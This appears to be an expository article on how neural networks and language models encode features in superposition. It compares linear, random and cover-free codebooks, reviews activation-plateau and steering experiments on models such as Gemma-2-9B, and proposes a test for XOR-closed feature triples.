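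*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026) describes a network that Gibson trained to name all the active items in a large vocabulary. Each item gets a sparse binary codeword, the hidden layer approximately computes the OR of the active codewords, and the output weights decode the items from the result. This resembles a Bloom filter, which stores a set by switching on a few bits for each member. A lookup reports an item if all its bits are on, even if other members switched them on, so it can produce the same false drops as Kautz and Singleton's card file.

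As with other codes for OR, a complete linear code would fail here as soon as two items are active. Gibson cautions that the mechanistic explanation is still incomplete and that larger models may work differently. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that nearly the same details of their network remain unexplained. For both networks, these include why the weights within a codeword aren't quite equal and why the trained version does better than the designed ones.

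The network trained to compute pairwise ANDs used dense codewords with two weight values, whereas theoretical constructions, as Newgas points out, generally rely on sparse weights. The ReLU identity applies to such dense codewords, so closure could do the most harm when a network uses them.

### An experiment to compare linear and random codebooks

None of these networks had a linear codebook. A direct comparison could fix the codewords and fit only a few numbers, as the 100-ReLU study did, but it would need a larger network. With 50 neurons and 127 features, two active features would cause four or five false alarms by chance even in a dense random codebook, which would hide the one that closure adds. With 480 neurons and 1,023 features, chance errors for two active features nearly disappear. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have trained a network with 500 neurons and 1,000 features, and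 its errors were again spread evenly over the features.

Four codebooks would cover the main cases:

- **Linear:** the 1,023 nonzero codewords from ten random basis words, with a positive weight for each 0 and an equally large negative weight for each 1.
- **Offset linear:** the same strings with the two weights exchanged, which is the same as XORing every codeword with the all-ones word. The code itself must not contain that word.
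- **Random:** an independent coin toss for every weight.
- **Cover-free:** polynomials of degree below 2 over the field with 32 elements, evaluated at 15 points and one-hot coded. Each codeword uses 15 of the 480 neurons and has at most one in common with any other.

The next table gives the expected number of spurious features per mixture when all active features have strength 1 and a readout reports every feature whose score is more than half that of an active one. For the first three codebooks, each neuron has a bias that cancels one positive weight. The cover-free codebook uses weights of 0 and 1 without a bias. The numbers follow from the ReLU identity and a normal approximation, and nobody appears to have measured them.

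| Codebook | Two active features | Three active features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 1 | about 4 |
| Offset linear | almost 0 | about 1 |
| Random | almost 0 | about 0.1 |
| Cover-free | 0 | 0 |

The experiment should count spurious and missed features separately, and record whether each spurious feature is the XOR of active ones. Reading the sum before the ReLU would be a control, because the linear and random codebooks should then do about equally well. After the ReLU, even the best readout would identify an active pair in the linear codebook only a third of the time, because three pairs share each output.

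The cover-free codebook differs from the others in both density and structure, so it should be compared with a sparse random codebook. The comparison should include mixtures of ten or more features. If the readout checks whether all of a feature's neurons are on, the cover-free guarantee holds for mixtures of up to 14 features, while random codewords of the same length produce more false alarms as the mixture grows.

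A second stage could start from each of these codebooks and train all the weights. Even small differences between the weights within a codeword would break the exact ties between pairs in the linear codebook, so training might easily escape closure. Training on data in which some features are the AND of two others would also be worthwhile, because it might give those features the codewords that closure requires.

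## Measurements of single features and mixtures in language models

Nobody has a complete codebook for a large language model, so researchers can't read its codewords from the weights as they can in a small network. They can instead change an activation vector slightly and measure how much the activations in later layers change. In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used this method to compare single candidate features with mixtures of two.

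### Activation plateaus

Their method builds on an observation about GPT-2. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took the activation vector that an early layer produces for a piece of text and rotated it in random directions without changing its length. The model's output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output changed immediately. They call the region around a real activation where the output barely changes an activation plateau.

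Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that these stable regions form during training and become more sharply defined as training continues or models grow. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, traced their origin in GPT-2 Large by gradually moving an activation from one text's value to another's. They found that each layer flattened the plateaus a little more. Freezing the output of the feedforward blocks, which contain the neurons, removed the plateaus completely, while freezing the output of the attention blocks, which carry information between words, made little difference.

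Hänni and colleagues' theory predicts plateaus, because a network that corrects errors should ignore small ones. But a commenter on the 2024 post argued that a model without superposition would have them too. Similar texts usually need similar outputs, so any model that works well has to tolerate small differences. Heimersheim agreed that plateaus can't show whether a model uses superposition.

### Pushing towards one feature or two

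Comparing single features with mixtures tests whether error correction protects particular feature directions. If it does, a push along one feature should leave the plateau sooner than an equally long push split between two.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built most of their candidate features from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The average difference in activations between the two sets of prompts gives a contrastive direction, in this case for gender. They made 33 of these directions, for 14 concepts, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. Of the 528 possible pairs, they kept the 318 with an overlap below 0.1.

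The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B. They took the layer 2 activations of 30 short web texts and rotated each vector towards one direction, towards another, and towards blends of the two. They then measured how far the activations at the second-to-last layer moved and took the median over the texts. The plateau counts as broken when this distance reaches half of its maximum along the less responsive of the two directions.

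They then fitted the exponent p, which they had also used to describe their small error-correcting network. If two directions need equally large pushes on their own, an equal blend needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large. At p = 2, the blend needs the same push as either direction alone.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% confidence interval | Extra push for an equal blend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
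| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

The last three rows are controls. The differences between random texts are the strictest control, because they come from the same averaging procedure as the contrastive directions but have no shared concept. Gradually rotating contrastive directions towards random ones also lowered p from about 2.4 to 2.0.

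The contrastive result is small, but it held in five more models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families, and when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the layers, the texts, the threshold or the measure of distance. The mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout. The evidence for MELBO directions is weaker, since their interval almost reaches 2. MELBO also searches for directions with an unusually large effect on later layers, so blends of its directions might have less effect even if none of them were features.

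The result for sparse autoencoders comes only from Gemma-2-9B. It seems to conflict with *Finding features in transformers*, a preliminary report from March 2026, which found that sparse-autoencoder directions needed pushes about as large as random directions did, while contrastive directions needed much smaller ones. Both results can be true because the exponent compares a blend with its two components, so it can exceed 2 even if the model responds weakly to both. The two studies also chose their autoencoder directions differently.

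### How many directions a response can favour

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that a network needs p > 2 to correct errors in superposition. They model the downstream change caused by a push v as a function of

Σ wᵢ |fᵢ·v|ᵖ,

where fᵢ is the direction of feature i and wᵢ is the model's sensitivity to it. If p is 2, this sum equals vᵀAv for a matrix A with as many rows and columns as there are dimensions. In n dimensions, A has at most n nonzero eigenvalues, so the response can't single out more than n directions however many features the sum contains.

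Suppose 100,000 features have random directions in 1,000 dimensions and all weights are 1. With p = 2, a push of length 1 along a feature gives a sum of about 101, of which 1 comes from the feature itself and 100 from its small overlaps with the others. A push in a random direction gives about 100, so the feature hardly stands out. A higher power shrinks small overlaps much more than large ones. With p = 4, a push along the feature gives about 1.3 and a push in a random direction gives about 0.3.

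We can also calculate how many features it takes for the overlaps to contribute as much as the feature itself.

| Exponent p | Features in 1,000 dimensions |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 2.42 | about 3,600 |
| 3 | about 20,000 |
| 4 | about 330,000 |

Taken at face value, p = 2.42 is therefore compatible with only moderate superposition, at least if all features have similar weights. The true exponent may be higher, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's features. In the small network, using directions that overlapped the true features by about 0.8 lowered p from 3–3.4 to 2.3–2.6. The measurements also don't prove that the model has more features than dimensions, since 33 favoured directions would easily fit without superposition.

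### Basins and curved surfaces

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that a plateau could reflect broad basins of attraction, regions within which later layers pull activations together. A plateau may therefore have nothing to do with correcting errors in individual features.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues later found such basins in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models (*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, 2026). They measured how much a few layers stretch or compress the space between activations. Between two real activations there is usually a band where the layers push nearby points apart. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones typically share one basin, with no band between them.

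In Llama 3.1 8B, English, Chinese and Greek texts each have their own basin. Pushing an English activation into the Chinese basin usually makes the model continue in Chinese. Finlayson and colleagues chose the size of the push separately for each activation, so that the activation landed at the lowest point of the target basin. On web text, this produced 77.9% Chinese tokens, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed push.

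Basins alone don't explain why p exceeds 2, because p depends on the shape of the boundary. If the boundary consists of one flat wall across direction A and another across direction B, an equal blend needs a push 41% larger than A or B alone to reach it, and p is infinite. If a single flat wall cuts diagonally across both directions, the blend needs a push 29% smaller, and p is 1. A round boundary gives p = 2. Finlayson and colleagues didn't measure p, so it is unknown whether the basins they found have a shape that gives p above 2.

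Alternatively, real activations might lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and the model might correct small deviations from it. Features might then have no fixed directions, so it would make little sense to ask whether their codebook is linear or random.

In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponent p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They conclude that p > 2 is probably necessary for a direction to be a feature, but not sufficient.

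### What the exponent says about codebooks

As in the small network, the exponent can't distinguish random codebooks from random linear ones, because it compares a blend of A and B only with A and B, not with a third feature C.

This may be evidence that the codewords are sparse. In the small network, p exceeded 2 because each feature used few neurons. If language models work similarly, their codewords are too sparse for a complete linear code. However, the small network had one hidden layer and an unusual activation function, so it is only weak evidence about language models.

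A spurious third feature would also change the later layers, so the plateau would break sooner and p would be lower. But many other things affect p, and a single distance can't show which features caused it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim show generated text for only one blend. Pushing Gemma towards both poverty and femininity produced a sentence about a homeless woman, with no obvious third topic, as a mixture should.

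### Concept vectors that add up

Some concept vectors in language models approximately equal the sum of others. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) compared the average activation for "diagonally above and left" with the sum of those for "above" and "left". The overlap for four such combinations averaged 0.99 in a small subspace found by principal component analysis, but only 0.40 in the full activation space. An overlap of 0.40 is far above chance for vectors with thousands of entries, but the sum then accounts for just 16% of the combined vector's squared length.

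This resembles closure, but for real sums instead of XOR. The two cases are easy to tell apart by their overlaps. If A and B have perpendicular vectors of equal length and C's vector is their real sum, C has an overlap of 0.71 with each. In a typical linear codebook, the codeword a ⊕ b has almost no overlap with a or b. Real additive relations therefore affect even an inner-product readout, which will detect C whenever A and B are active, as it should for "above" and "left".

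Sparse autoencoders can produce such relations themselves. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six directions, one for each colour and shape. A larger one might learn nine, including one for "blue square", because training rewards it for using fewer active directions. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first and found that many were combinations. One for Einstein, for example, split into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A dictionary can therefore contain sums of its own entries even if the language model has no separate feature for them.

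Analogies involve four vectors. If king − queen = man − woman, then king + woman = queen + man, so two different pairs have the same real sum, and no readout of that sum can determine which pair was active. Sidon sets avoid this ambiguity under XOR.

Such relations hold much more exactly in some representations than in others. In networks trained on short number sequences, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) found the correct fourth member of an analogy 99.2% of the time. In sparse-autoencoder directions, *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) at first found mostly noise, and found clearer parallelograms only after removing distracting dimensions. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) attributes the analogies in trained word vectors to statistics about which words occur together, so they aren't evidence of an algebraic code.

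### When related features help one another

Word statistics can also make overlaps useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress a record of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage, then restore the record with a ReLU readout. Words that often occur together received overlapping codewords. When "December" and "Christmas" are both present, for example, the codeword of "December" strengthens the readout for "Christmas".

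The network depends almost entirely on related words to restore "Beatles". It fails when "Beatles" is the only word in the input, but does much better in real passages, where related words are usually present. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved its readout. When the same related words appear without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false signal they produce.

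Prieto and colleagues found more of this sharing when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. Giving each of M features its own full-strength codeword takes a total squared weight of about M, while using the main patterns of co-occurrence in m dimensions takes only m. With 800 dimensions, a readout without a ReLU could recover the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed the ReLU.

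A mixture can therefore raise a third feature's readout even when the codewords aren't closed under XOR, and this sometimes helps the network. The experiment also shows why independently drawn codewords may be a poor model of learned ones. But the network only stores word lists and doesn't compute anything with them.

In all 40 published language-model dictionaries that Borobia and colleagues examined, some feature becomes impossible to separate with a weighted sum and threshold when 4 to 40 fewer features are active than in a random codebook of the same shape. But this comparison covers the worst possible mixtures, which may never occur in real text.

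### A test for triples

A test for closure would have to look for triples of features in which any two trigger the third. Researchers would push a real activation along A, along B and along both, then use a dictionary to read the other features after the next layer of neurons. If r is the readout for a third feature C, the interaction is

r(A and B) − r(A) − r(B) + r(neither).

The interaction is zero if the effects of A and B on C add up. With a complete linear codebook and one ReLU per codeword entry, each pair A and B has one C for which the interaction is about as large as the readouts of A and B. A random codebook should produce no such triples beyond chance.

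The dictionary would have to be large. Suppose a model has about a million features that are closed under XOR. Thirty-three features chosen at random form 5,456 triples, of which only 0.005 are expected to be closed. If a dictionary contains 16,384 of the features, it has a 1/64 chance of including the feature that completes a given pair. Testing 528 pairs should then reveal about eight closed triples. The test would cover more than eight million combinations of a pair and a third feature, so researchers would have to repeat the strongest results on new texts and compare them with pushes in random directions.

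Other causes could produce similar results. A "blue square" feature would respond to "blue" and "square" because its vector is the sum of theirs. A "Beatles" feature might respond to two band members' names together but to neither alone, because only the combined signal exceeds the ReLU's threshold. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that pushing along a feature with many close neighbours also activates those neighbours. All three effects depend on positive overlaps, so the test should count only triples whose members have almost no overlap and rarely occur together.

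Existing experiments on pairs come close but don't answer the question. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) measured how 1,024 combinations of 16 features affected Llama-3.1 8B's answers to 1,400 exam questions. Adding an interaction term for each pair raised the agreement between the predicted and actual rankings of the combinations from 0.59 to 0.78. Features in this model therefore interact, but we can't tell from a total score whether a third feature was responsible.

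*PolySAE* (2026) tested for particular third concepts by choosing pairs of features in GPT-2 Small that should together produce a compound concept, then pushing activations along the sum of the two vectors. This often failed with vectors from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Vectors from an autoencoder trained with interactions between features worked better for 21 of 27 concepts. These compounds were related in meaning to their parts, whereas the third feature in a linear code could be about anything.

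No published study appears to have run the triple test. The best first trial would be on a small network with a built-in linear codebook, to check that the test can detect closure. If it can, a negative result in a language model would show that closure causes few errors at the layers tested. The codebook could still be linear, because the ambiguity disappears if the weights mix the codewords' entries before they reach the neurons.
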